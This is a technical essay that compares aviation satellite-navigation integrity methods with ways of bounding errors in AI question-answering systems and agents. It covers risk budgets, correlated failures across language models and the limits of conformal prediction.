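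*Beyond Dead Reckoning*, the proposal for tracking vehicles through tunnels, has a good model for the list of failures. It names eight that average accuracy can hide and gives a defence and a test for each. In one, the system confuses two cars in dense traffic and assigns each car's path to the other, though the set of paths still looks right. A question-answering system could similarly report one customer's correct account balance as another's. The proposal assigns no probabilities to the failures, so its list is not a budget. The camera landing system has both a list and a probability, but its designers assumed the probability.

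Listing the causes of wrong answers is better than listing kinds of unusual question. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) separate three kinds of monitor in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*. One checks whether the system is within its intended operating conditions, another whether an input resembles the training data, and a third whether the model is likely to fail on that input. They note that unfamiliarity is at best a rough guide to error, because a model can handle an unfamiliar input and fail on a familiar one.

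### False alarms in the same budget

About 90% of questions have no fault. If each of the three checks wrongly flags 2% of these, false alarms affect up to 5.4% of all questions. If the checks also catch as many faults as the budget requires, the system declines about 15.3% of questions and answers 84.7%. Its selective risk is about 0.12%, and roughly a third of its abstentions are needless.

The company can set separate limits for false alarms and missed errors, but it may find that no threshold satisfies both. A receiver can raise its protection level to meet both limits, but a system with only a confidence score can't, because the threshold that meets the limit on missed errors also determines the false-alarm rate. If that rate is too high, the engineers have to find a better score or accept more false alarms. *Learn then Test* can at least check both limits at once.

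### What happens after a warning

A pilot can break off an approach, but someone who asks a question and gets "I don't know" may have no safe alternative. They may guess, or ask another chatbot that rarely abstains. If that leaves them with a wrong answer, the company that runs the first system would still record a safe abstention.

Sending declined questions to staff is safer but expensive. At 10,000 questions a day, the invented system would send them about 1,530. If each took five minutes, the company would need 16 people working eight-hour days.

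A system could also have responses between answering and declining. *Beyond Dead Reckoning* proposes three states:

- In the nominal state, the error bound is within the alert limit and all checks pass.
- In the degraded state, the bound is too large or the system has lost some of its sensors.
- In the fallback state, the system can't trust the vehicle's identity, the timing or the bound itself.

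A vehicle that receives this status could leave more room around itself or switch to a minimum-risk mode. If the tunnel system can't determine which of two tracks belongs to a vehicle, it can keep both possibilities open. Similarly, a question-answering system could show two candidate answers with the passages that support them, and hand the question to a person when it can't rely on its document search at all.

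This only counts as a warning if people act on it. If most users take whichever answer comes first, many of the errors in effect come without a warning. EASA (2026) warns more generally, in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, that operators may trust a system too much or too little and that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. The company would therefore have to measure what users do after a warning as well as how often the system gives one.

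A system also needs a rule for returning to normal operation. When a vehicle leaves a tunnel, the proposed system relies on the satellite position again only after new measurements have agreed with the predicted position several times in a row and passed other checks. Similarly, a company whose document index had become corrupted could require a run of correct answers to test questions before putting its question-answering system back into service.

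### Time to alert when an AI agent acts

A system that only answers questions can deliver its warning with the answer. An AI agent, which uses a model to carry out tasks such as sending email or paying bills, may act before a check has finished. Suppose an agent reads an invoice and pays it two seconds later, but checking the amount takes ten seconds. Any warning arrives eight seconds after the payment, which is too late if the payment is final, however accurate the check is, but soon enough if the bank allows cancellations for half an hour.

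The time to alert therefore has to depend on the action. Designers could let an agent carry out reversible actions while the checks run and delay irreversible ones until the checks finish. A warning would also have to identify which actions the error affected. If an agent misreads a document at step 3 and nobody notices until step 20, stopping it then still leaves 17 steps to review.

Some information is correct when an agent reads it but wrong by the time the agent acts. The tunnel system's output includes a timestamp and a period of validity so that a vehicle can reject an old position. An agent could add both to facts such as prices and stock levels, and read them again once they expire.

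### What aviation regulators ask of machine learning

EASA has applied requirements to machine learning in individual projects since 2022. After receiving a proposal to put a neural network in an aircraft system, it found that its existing rules didn't adequately cover explainability or ethics. *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) therefore required applicants to show that they met every applicable objective in EASA's first guidance document.

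The second edition of that guidance, from March 2024, has several objectives for monitoring a system in use. The system should be able to check that:

- its inputs stay within the specified operating limits, in both range and distribution;
- its outputs stay within the specified performance limits;
- its confidence stays within the level specified for the operation.

EASA also wants the results recorded, along with enough data to reconstruct the system's inputs and outputs before an incident and to detect trends. These monitoring objectives resemble parts of the navigation design, but they contain no numerical limit on how often a monitor may miss an error.

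If a company's tax documents end in 2025, a question about 2026 is out of range. If customers start asking longer and more complicated questions about 2024, each one may be within range, but the distribution of questions has changed, and the fault rates probably have too.

Operating limits are harder to specify for machine learning than for most equipment. Dario and colleagues observe that engineers often choose machine learning because they can't fully specify the conditions. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) explains that EASA wants evidence of no safety gaps within the limits, and suggests dividing the range of conditions into small cells and checking the data in each. Ten conditions with five levels each would produce about 9.8 million cells. A landing camera's conditions, such as distance and light, can be measured,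 but nobody has a short list of variables that describes every question.

*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) proposes deriving the limits of a system's operating conditions from data and using them to detect when the system is about to leave those conditions. A company could start with simpler limits on language, subject, dates and which documents the system may use. These limits would exclude some unsuitable questions, but they wouldn't show that the system answers the remaining ones safely.

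In November 2025, EASA published a proposed rule, NPA 2025-07, to set detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU's AI Act, according to its consultation page. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the public comment period ended in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet published its responses in September. A second proposal is to apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation. Until EASA adopts a rule, the 2024 objectives are guidance, although EASA can apply them to individual certification projects.

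The 2024 guidance covers machine learning, including deep learning, but leaves large language models for later editions. EASA's 2026 paper has a principle that would suit a question-answering tool. A tool may not need formal qualification if people fully and independently verify its output, but it does if they rely on the output without such checks. A mechanic who checks every answer against the maintenance manual could therefore use a less thoroughly tested system than one who tightens a bolt to whatever torque the system gives.

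### Who could make commitments for a changing model?

The developer of a language model controls the updates but doesn't know every customer's documents and questions, so it is in a weaker position than a satellite operator to publish commitments. In the invented budget, the 2% rate of wrong retrievals depends on the company's documents, and the 3% rate of misreadings depends on both the documents and the model. The developer could not honestly promise either number to all its customers.

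A developer could promise to keep a model version unchanged for a stated period, announce changes in advance and publish error rates on fixed tests. The company using the model would then have to measure its own fault rates and take responsibility for the whole system. This resembles the FAA's position that the people who design and maintain an AI system are accountable for it, unless the law assigns responsibility to someone else.

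The FAA also distinguishes models that stay fixed in service from those that keep learning. A designer can retrain a fixed model with data from service, but each new version needs its own safety assurance, which limits how often the model can be updated. The FAA treats systems that learn in service as a research topic that may need new regulations. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), an American government report, still describes uncertainty about how to certify even fixed models with confidence.

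Retesting after every update is a reasonable precaution for question answering too. A threshold set for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, for example, might not be safe for Mythos 5.1, which declines fewer questions. If grading one answer takes three minutes, the direct test of 3,000 questions takes 150 hours. A company that adopted six new versions a year would spend 900 hours on grading, about half of one person's working year. It could reduce this work by skipping some versions, provided the developer kept the old version running.

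## Can agreement between AI answers replace redundant satellites?

Comparing AI answers can reveal some errors, but agreement between them is much weaker evidence than agreement between satellites. Most satellite faults affect a single satellite, so its measurements don't match the others. Language models often make the same mistakes, even when different companies built them, and comparing answers can't reveal an error that every model makes. Checks that don't rely on a language model, such as running code or looking up a record, can catch some of these errors, but only for certain kinds of question.

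### When a whole constellation is wrong

RAIM has the same weakness when one mistake on the ground affects a whole constellation. *Advanced RAIM* warns that in the worst case the faulty measurements all agree on the same wrong position. A likely cause is an error in the Earth orientation parameters, which describe how the Earth is turned relative to the satellites' orbits. If these are wrong by one arcsecond (1/3,600 of a degree), every satellite's calculated position rotates around the Earth by that angle. The receiver's calculated position shifts with them by up to about 31 metres, but the residuals don't change. An error of 1.3 arcseconds could push the position error past the 40-metre horizontal limit for LPV-200 without setting off an alarm.

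GLONASS has had faults of this scale. During the change of clock reference, the measured distances conflicted only because operators switched the satellites one at a time. If they had switched all the satellites at once, receivers would have treated the change as part of their own clock error and still found the right position.

On 1 April 2014, every GLONASS satellite began broadcasting a wrong position. Beutler, Dach and colleagues, in *GLONASS in April, What Went Wrong*, report errors of up to 200 kilometres in each coordinate, which lasted up to 10 hours on some satellites. A receiver manufacturer quoted in GPS World's *Altus Positioning Systems Pinpoints Cause for GLONASS Default* believed that the control centre had uploaded orbital positions that were ahead of their time stamps. The satellites travel almost 4 kilometres per second, so a one-minute shift would put their broadcast positions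 off by about 240 kilometres. No satellite broadcast a warning that it was unhealthy, according to van Diggelen (2014). GPS World's *GLONASS Fumbles Forward* explains that operators could correct each satellite only as it passed over control stations in Russia.

A receiver that also tracks GPS can compute a position from GPS alone and compare it with the position from both constellations. ARAIM includes this comparison to avoid what the *ARAIM milestone 2 report* calls a "brittle dependence" on the health of the constellations. But a second constellation helps only if the receiver makes the comparison. During the 2014 fault, a receiver in Seoul that used both GPS and GLONASS had errors of up to 10 kilometres. The fault severely affected 60 of 180 receivers in a worldwide monitoring network.

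ARAIM also assumes that two constellations won't fail together. If each has a fault probability of 10⁻⁴ and they fail independently, both fail with probability 10⁻⁸, a tenth of a total risk budget of 10⁻⁷. But if GPS failed in just 1% of the cases when GLONASS did, the probability would be 10⁻⁶, ten times the budget. Ignoring this risk is reasonable for constellations with separate satellites, software and ground stations, but much harder to defend for language models.

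### The arithmetic of shared misses

Suppose two checks on an AI answer each miss 1% of errors. If they fail independently, 0.01% of errors get past both. But if the second check misses half of the errors that the first one misses, 0.5% get past both, which is 50 times as many.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If the checks miss errors with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their misses have correlation ρ, then

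P(both miss) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

For two checks that each miss 1%, it gives these values:

| Correlation | Both miss | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.02% | 2 times |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 11 times |
| 0.26 | 0.27% | 27 times |
| 0.5 | 0.51% | 50 times |

A correlation of 0.01 between two checks' errors can double the number of errors that escape both. In the invented risk budget, two checks that each miss 7% of cases would both miss about 0.5% of cases if their errors were independent, and about 2.4% if their errors had a correlation of 0.3.

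Testing for independence takes a lot of data, since confirming a joint miss rate of no more than 0.01% would take about 30,000 known errors with no joint misses. Butler and Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the far lower failure rates that life-critical software requires.

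### Programs that failed together

Software engineers tested this assumption long before language models existed. They had proposed having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions and taking the majority result. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported a test of the idea. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests before the researchers ran it on a million random inputs.

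Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others was right on more than 99% of inputs. If the programs had failed independently at those rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They did so on 1,255, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the wrong result in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers.

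Supporters of the method criticized the experiment, and the researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents from several companies, which wrote programs in three languages. Forty-eight programs passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million inputs, two or more of these programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

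The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle that contains three points. Many agents used the circle that passes through all three, which is too large when the points form an obtuse triangle. Agents from different companies made this mistake, and it appeared in all three languages.

Majority voting still helped, but far less than it would have if the programs had failed independently. A single program failed on an average of 387 inputs per million, and a majority of three failed on 131. With independent failures at the same rates, a majority of three would have failed on fewer than one. Voting removed the worst outliers, including a program that failed 10,469 times, but the worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs.

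### Asking the same model again

The simplest form of redundancy is to ask one model the same question several times, as semantic entropy does. But a model may tend to give the same wrong answer each time. If it gives that answer with a probability of 60% on each independent sample, the majority is wrong 68% of the time with 5 samples and 98% of the time with 101. More samples give a better estimate of what the model tends to say, which may not be true. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) found that this tendency was essentially enough to explain wrong agreement among samples from open-weight models, without a further explanation such as additional dependence between samples.

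*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers collected by 53 participants in a graduate course, who sampled each model 50 times per question. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples gave the same answer in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong 48% of the time. GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement less often, in 62% of cases, and was then wrong 36% of the time. High agreement was therefore a weaker sign of correctness in the more consistent model. These are older models, but an exploratory check on three newer Claude models also found overconfidence in the strongest one.

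Changing the prompt doesn't remove the problem. The participants wrote their own prompts, yet on 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for everyone who tested the question. This evidence is only suggestive, because an average of 2.5 people tested each question and they may have shared ideas. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) reports a stronger test, using medical questions on which eight candidate answers agreed. Telling the model to argue against the consensus changed none of 746 consensus answers.

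### Asking several models

Different models make more varied mistakes than repeated samples of one model. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) measured an error correlation of 0.80 between samples of one model and 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy. Even the errors of different models are therefore far from independent.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of several hundred models on two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, where random choice would give 33%. On the other, which has more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors. Pairs of more accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even after the researchers accounted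 for company and architecture. If this pattern continues, better models will make fewer errors but share a larger proportion of them.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows the same pattern. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent votes a panel is worth. For *k* models whose errors have an average correlation *r*, the number is

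*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent voters. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise that number above 2.6. Changing the prompt or the sampling temperature made little difference. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Unanimous answers were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% expected under independence. However, the correct label was the majority choice of 100 people, and many items were ambiguous, so some of these errors may be differences of interpretation. *Hidden Clones* (2026) similarly found that 17 models that answer questions about images were equivalent to fewer than three independent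 voters.

Even a low correlation between pairs doesn't ensure that a larger group is safe. Take three models and four questions:

| | Wrong answers, group A | Wrong answers, group B |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | Questions 1 and 2 | Questions 1 and 2 |
| Model 2 | Questions 1 and 3 | Questions 1 and 3 |
| Model 3 | Questions 1 and 4 | Questions 2 and 3 |

In both groups, each model is wrong on half of the questions, and any two models are both wrong on a quarter. But all three models in group A are wrong on question 1, while group B always has at least one right answer. Chen proves that pairwise correlations can't determine how often a whole group fails, so engineers have to measure that rate directly.

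Chen did so for 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All of them were wrong on 17 of 330 problems from MATH-500, a set of competition problems. In smaller groups of models, all were wrong on 5 of 63 hard programming problems and on 10 of 79 GPQA questions asked without answer options. In a multiple-choice test of GPQA, at least one model was right on every question.

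Multiple-choice questions can be worse than open-ended ones for a system that uses agreement to decide when to answer, even though they look safer. When there are few options, some model will often pick the right one by luck, but models that are wrong are also more likely to pick the same option. Without options, the models may all be wrong in different ways, and their disagreement is a reason to abstain.

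Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, found this difference with four models from different companies. All four gave the same wrong answer on none of 60 problems from the AIME mathematics competition, 0.4% of MATH-500 problems, 3.0% of GPQA questions and 14.3% of questions from MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test with ten options per question. The MMLU-Pro figure may be too high, because the panel's accuracy was only 46%, while Chen recorded 85% for one of its members on questions from the same test. The mathematics results are the best evidence for relying on agreement. If models rarely make the same mistake, a unanimous answer deserves more trust, and a panel of different models does better than repeated samples from one model.

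Choosing models for their diversity can also help. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared diverse groups of models with other groups of similar ability, and the diverse groups gave fewer wrong answers on all ten tests. The largest improvement was on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, where the diverse groups gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions. They also gave 1.2 fewer right answers and left 5.5 more questions unanswered, which would be worthwhile if a wrong answer did much more harm than an abstention. On most of the other tests, the diverse groups gave more right answers as well as fewer wrong ones.

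### A second model as judge

A system can instead have one model answer and another judge the answer. If both models make the same mistake, the judge will approve it. Kim and colleagues used strong models' answers to mark other models' work. These judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models because they marked shared mistakes as correct. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models classified students' difficulties in 100 items from mathematics tutoring. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.76 to 0.78 with one another but only 0.52 to 0.60 with the human consensus.

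Gorbett and colleagues studied a simpler case, in which two models judge whether the same claims are true or false. They used 15 open-weight models with up to 405 billion parameters. In a comparison on equal terms, both models accepted 13% of the false claims in their text answers, while probes of both models' activations classified 9% as true. The probes did better only because they were more accurate, since their errors were at least as correlated as those in the text answers.

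Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between probes of one kind from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another kind of probe that share rose slightly. At these error rates, choosing a more accurate judge can matter more than choosing one from another company. Correlation matters more for checks that rarely miss anything, as the table for two 1% checks shows.

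### No equation links the answers

Satellites would have another advantage even if models made independent errors. Each satellite measures a different distance, and the equation *y* = *Gx* + *n* links all these distances to one position. If one satellite's clock is wrong, its distance no longer fits the position that the others imply. Asking ten models when a treaty was signed is more like measuring the distance to one satellite ten times. The answers can only be checked against each other, because no geometry links them to anything else.

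Some answers do have to satisfy constraints. If a model reads the items and the total from an invoice, the items should add up to the total. Gorbett and colleagues create a constraint by asking about pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so if a model accepts both, a checker can detect the error without knowing which claim is false.

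Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10. In 6 of those, both also accept the true claim, so the contradiction reveals the error. In the other 4, at least one model rejects the true claim, so the test can't certify a shared error. If both reject it, their answers are consistent but wrong, as with a satellite fault of the form *Gδ*. In the experiments, contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in text answers, after the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes. For the probes, the figure was as low as 5%, because training on both claims had made some of them consistent even when wrong.

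### Checks of a different kind

The best reply to these results is that a system can check its answers against something other than another language model. An aviation receiver does this when it uses a barometric altimeter as a fifth measurement. The altimeter measures air pressure, so wrong orbit data from a satellite can't affect it. After the 2014 GLONASS failure, Richard Langley of the University of New Brunswick told GPS World that it was another reason to have backups, including some that aren't satellite systems.

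Running code is a good example of a check for AI, because the computer executes the program as written and doesn't repeat the model's misunderstanding. In Chen's experiment, tests exposed the failures on all five programming problems that every model got wrong. But tests only catch errors on the inputs they include. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, 21 of the 48 programs that passed 200 tests failed later. If a program fails on 419 inputs per million, 200 random tests have only about an 8% chance of catching it. Someone also has to supply the right outputs, and if the same model writes both the program and the tests, both may contain the same mistake.

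A formal proof checker verifies every step of a proof against fixed logical rules, so it has no such gap in its inputs. It can't check whether the formal statement expresses what the user wanted to prove, so a person still has to read the statement. The method also doesn't work for questions that nobody can state formally.

Looking up a record works for more everyday questions. *Unanimously Wrong* tested how much this helps when a language model reads the results, using medical questions. Between 13% and 22% of the unanimous answers were wrong on the three main sets of questions. When given retrieved evidence against its answer, the model changed 14% to 26.5% of the wrong answers but only 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones. It changed just 1% of the wrong answers when given irrelevant documents, so the improvement depended on the content of the evidence.

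The improvement is smaller than it may appear from those percentages. Suppose 1,000 unanimous answers include 150 wrong ones, and the system abstains whenever the evidence changes the answer. If that happens for 20% of the wrong answers and 4% of the right ones, the system withholds 30 wrong answers and 34 right ones. Its error rate falls from 15% to 12.8%. The other 120 wrong answers remain, perhaps because the same model has to interpret the evidence and determine whether to accept it. For a structured fact such as an account balance, an ordinary program could compare the answer with the database directly. It would miss an error only if the record was wrong or the program looked up the wrong one.

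A physical measurement can be an even better check, but only for something that exists and that an instrument can reach. For example, a robot can weigh a part to check that it picked up the right one, but no instrument can check whether a summary is fair or whether a contract clause will hold up in court.

Questions without an outside check can therefore account for most of the remaining risk. Suppose a system makes 100 errors, 60 on questions that a program can check and 40 on questions that only another model can judge. If the program misses 1 of the 60 and the other model misses half of the 40, 21 errors get through, 20 of them on questions the program can't check. A perfect program would only reduce the total to 20. To do much better, the system would have to abstain on the questions without an outside check or send them to a person.

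## Does the guarantee hold for the case at hand or only on average?

An aviation error bound has to hold under the worst conditions an aircraft could credibly meet, while a conformal guarantee usually holds only on average over all cases. An AI system can therefore meet its overall target and still fail more than half the time on one kind of question. Calibrating separately for each kind of question reduces this problem, but no method can eliminate it without assumptions about the data. Even the average guarantee can fail if users start asking different questions or someone changes the model's settings.

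### Average risk and specific risk

In 2011, Pullen and colleagues compared two ways of calculating integrity risk. Average risk treats every unknown condition as random and weights it by its probability. Specific risk assumes the presence, in its worst form, of any credible condition that someone could have known about. The researchers wrote their own definition of specific risk because they knew of no agreed definition in aviation.

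Average risk and specific risk calculations both treat receiver noise as random, because nobody can know it in advance. But specific risk treats a disturbance in the ionosphere as certain to be present, because someone with the right instruments could know about it.

Suppose storms occur on 1 day in 1,000, and the probability of a large error without a warning is 10⁻⁵ per approach on a stormy day and 10⁻⁸ on any other day. The average is about 2 × 10⁻⁸, a tenth of the LPV-200 limit, so the system would pass a test of average risk. It would fail a test of specific risk, because the risk on a stormy day is 50 times the limit.

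Aviation requires engineers to assess specific risk. They consider hazards one at a time, so they needn't assume that a storm and an unrelated clock fault happen together. But once they judge a type of hazard credible, they ignore how improbable its worst form is.

### A 40-metre error that shapes the design

A ground-based augmentation system is a station at an airport that measures errors in satellite signals and broadcasts corrections to nearby aircraft. If the signal delay caused by the ionosphere changes sharply over a few kilometres, a correction that is right at the airport can be wrong for an approaching aircraft. Pullen and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the vertical error could reach 40 metres. They believe the probability of the necessary combination of factors is almost certainly below 1 in 10 billion per approach. That is less than 0.05% of the total risk allowed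 for the approach, which is 2 in 10 million.

Specific risk still requires protection against the disturbance, which the monitors might not detect in time. The station therefore checks the combinations of satellites that an aircraft could be using. If the worst error for a combination exceeds 28 metres, the station exaggerates the uncertainties it broadcasts. This raises the aircraft's protection level above the 10-metre alert limit, so the aircraft can't use that combination. In a 24-hour example for Newark Airport, the station had to at least double one of its uncertainty figures most of the time.

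Pullen and colleagues object that specific risk mixes an estimate of risk with a decision about how much risk to accept. The operator of a ship or truck may want to make that decision differently but can't separate the two. With average risk, such users could have protection levels two to five times smaller at the same stated probability. WAAS's typical horizontal protection level of 15 to 20 metres would fall to 6 to 8 metres. The researchers also argue that engineers spend so much effort on a few peculiar cases that they may neglect others, such as several similar receivers failing together. Frequent loss of service could also make the airspace less safe.

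The point about neglected failures is hard to dismiss, because supposedly independent programs and models often fail together. But there are good reasons to use specific risk too. Pullen and colleagues accept that it has helped make flying safer. Passengers who fly during a storm gain nothing from the low risk on calm days, and a storm can endanger many aircraft at once. Specific risk also depends less on probabilities that nobody can check. Directly supporting a failure rate of 1 in 10 billion would take 30 billion approaches without a failure.

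### The risk after excluding a satellite

A receiver's own test results can also show that the present case is riskier than average. In *On the Availability of Fault Detection and Exclusion*, Wang and Ober (2009) compared the expected risk, which engineers calculate from the error models alone, with the real-time risk, which is the risk given what the receiver has found during the flight. They showed by theory and simulation that the real-time risk is significantly higher once the receiver has detected and excluded a faulty satellite.

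Suppose a receiver excludes a satellite on 1 approach in 10,000, and 1 in 1,000 of those exclusions leads to a large error without a warning. Averaged over all approaches, exclusions add a risk of 10⁻⁷, which is half of the LPV-200 limit. For a pilot whose receiver has just excluded a satellite, the risk is 10⁻³, or 5,000 times the limit.

Wang and Ober conclude that the expected risk is the right measure only if the requirement allows averaging over many operations. If the limit applies to each operation, the receiver has to use the information it has. *Protection Levels after Fault Exclusion for Advanced RAIM* (Blanch, Walter and Enge, 2017) gives a formula for the error bound after an exclusion. The formula sets aside part of the risk budget in advance.

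### Ninety percent on average

Conformal prediction normally guarantees marginal coverage, which is an average over all the cases that might arrive. Conditional coverage would hold for each kind of case separately.

Suppose a company's system answers questions about two products. Nine tenths of the questions concern the new product, and their prediction sets contain the true answer 95% of the time. The rest concern an old product, and their sets contain it only 45% of the time. The average is

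0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%.

Of 1,000 questions, 900 are about the new product and 100 are about the old one. The system's answer sets leave out the right answer for 45 of the questions about the new product and 55 of those about the old one. The company can correctly advertise 90% coverage, but a customer asking about the old product has only a 45% chance of getting a set that contains the right answer.

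Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe a doctor who uses intervals with 95% marginal coverage to tell each patient how far a drug should lower their blood pressure. If no more than 5% of the patients are under 25, the intervals could be wrong for every patient in that group, provided they were right often enough for older patients.

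### Why no method can promise it for every case

Barber and colleagues restate an impossibility result from Vovk and from Lei and Wasserman about any method that guarantees conditional coverage whatever the distribution of the data. If a case's features vary continuously, so that no exact combination is likely to recur, the method's intervals must have infinite expected length at almost every combination.

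To see why, take one patient with an exact age, weight and set of test results. The calibration set almost certainly contains nobody within a narrow enough range around those values. Now imagine a second population that is identical except within that range, where the drug has a wildly different effect. The calibration data would almost certainly look the same in both populations, so the method would produce the same interval. To be right 95% of the time for such patients in the second population, the interval must usually include the wildly different effect. That effect could be any number, so every number must have at least a 95% chance of being in the interval, which makes its expected length infinite.

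The result doesn't apply to combinations that recur. If thousands of customers ask exactly the same question, the company can measure how often the system gets it right. But people can word questions in so many ways that most exact wordings are rare.

A weaker goal is for the 95% coverage to hold in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the patients. One simple way to ensure this is to use intervals with 99.5% marginal coverage, which miss at most 5 patients in 1,000. Even if all 5 belong to the same group of 100, coverage in that group is still 95%. With normally distributed errors, these intervals are about 43% wider than ordinary 95% intervals. For groups as small as 1%, the marginal coverage would have to be 99.95%, and the intervals would be about 78% wider.

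Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better than this. In a large but finite population where no two patients have identical features, a list of features can pick out any set of patients, including the 10% whose results are most extreme for people like them. The method can't distinguish such a population from a continuous one, so it has to cover 95% of even that 10%, which means missing at most 0.5% of patients overall.

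These theorems concern methods that assume nothing about the distribution, so they don't apply to a satellite receiver, which relies on an error model and a list of faults. Conformal methods can also add assumptions. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) describes a method by Zhang and Candès that achieves approximate conditional coverage by assuming that the scores come from a mixture of distributions.

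### Calibrating by group

Conformal prediction can guarantee coverage in each group if the groups are fixed in advance. The company would calibrate separately on questions about the old product, and the usual proof would apply within that group. The prediction sets for those questions would grow until they contained the true answer 90% of the time. This is close to a specific-risk guarantee for a fixed list of conditions.

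But each group needs its own labelled examples. If the company divided 1,000 calibration questions evenly among all combinations of 20 subjects and 5 languages, each of the 100 groups would have 10 examples. At a 90% target, each group's threshold would be the highest score among its examples. With 8 examples or fewer, the answer set would have to include every possible answer.

Groups can also overlap, such as all French questions and all questions about tax. When a case belongs to several groups, Barber and colleagues use the most cautious of those groups' thresholds. They measure how varied the groups are by their VC dimension, the size of the largest set of points that the groups can split in every possible way. If this number is small compared with the amount of calibration data, the intervals can be nearly as narrow as the best of their kind. If it exceeds about twice the number of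 labelled examples, no method can do better than the simple remedy of raising marginal coverage.

Calibration by group protects only the groups that someone has thought to define. If nobody records which product a question is about, the 45% stays hidden in the average.

### Coverage for the answers a system gives

Users often see only the cases a system has selected as interesting or safe. Angelopoulos and colleagues warn that coverage among selected cases can be far below the marginal rate, as in the earlier example where the single-label sets were wrong half the time. The remedy is to require coverage among selected cases and to calibrate on cases the system would have selected in the same way.

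Calibrating for the selected cases is easy when the selection rule is fixed. If a model answers only when its confidence is above 0.8, and 400 of 1,000 calibration questions meet that condition, the engineers calibrate on those 400. It is harder when selection depends on the other cases, for example if the system answers the 10 of the day's 100 questions it is most confident about. The engineers then have to check whether each calibration question would have made the top 10 in place of the new one. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) develops guarantees for such rules. These guarantees can hold given that the system selected a case, given how many cases it selected, or given exactly which ones.

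A limit on selective risk, such as Dong and Shinnou's, still applies only to the average over all answers given. Suppose a system gives 400 answers and 20 are wrong, for a selective risk of 5%. It could have made 8 errors in 360 answers about the new product and 12 errors in 40 answers about the old one. Customers with the old product would then face a 30% error rate.

### When the questions change

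Averages depend on the mixture of cases. If questions about the old product rise from a tenth to half of the total, coverage falls from 90% to

0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 45% = 70%.

The new questions are no longer exchangeable with the calibration set, even though the model and the difficulty of each kind of question have not changed. If the company had calibrated each product to 90% separately, the new mixture would still have 90% coverage.

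Weighted conformal prediction corrects for a change of mixture without requiring separate groups. Let *r*(*x*) be how many times more common a question *x* is now than it was during calibration. The method gives calibration example *i* a weight of

*r*(*x*ᵢ) / (Σⱼ *r*(*x*ⱼ) + *r*(*x*)),

where *x* is the new question. It assigns the remaining weight to an infinite score, because the new question's true score is unknown. The threshold is then the score at which the accumulated weight reaches 90%.

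With 900 calibration questions about the new product and 100 about the old one, the weights before normalization are 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 for each new-product question and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for each old-product question. Each product then counts for half of the total weight. But a few heavily weighted questions carry less information than many equally weighted ones. By the usual formula for effective sample size, (Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*², these 1,000 questions are equivalent to only about 360 equally weighted ones.

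If the calibration set had 99 questions about the new product and 1 about the old one, an incoming question about the old product would put a third of the total weight on the infinite score. This is more than the 10% the method can leave out, so the prediction set would include every answer.

The method also assumes that the same question has the same distribution of answers before and after the change. If a product's specifications change, old examples can be wrong no matter how carefully engineers weight them. Engineers also have to know *r*(*x*) or estimate it accurately, which is very difficult for text.

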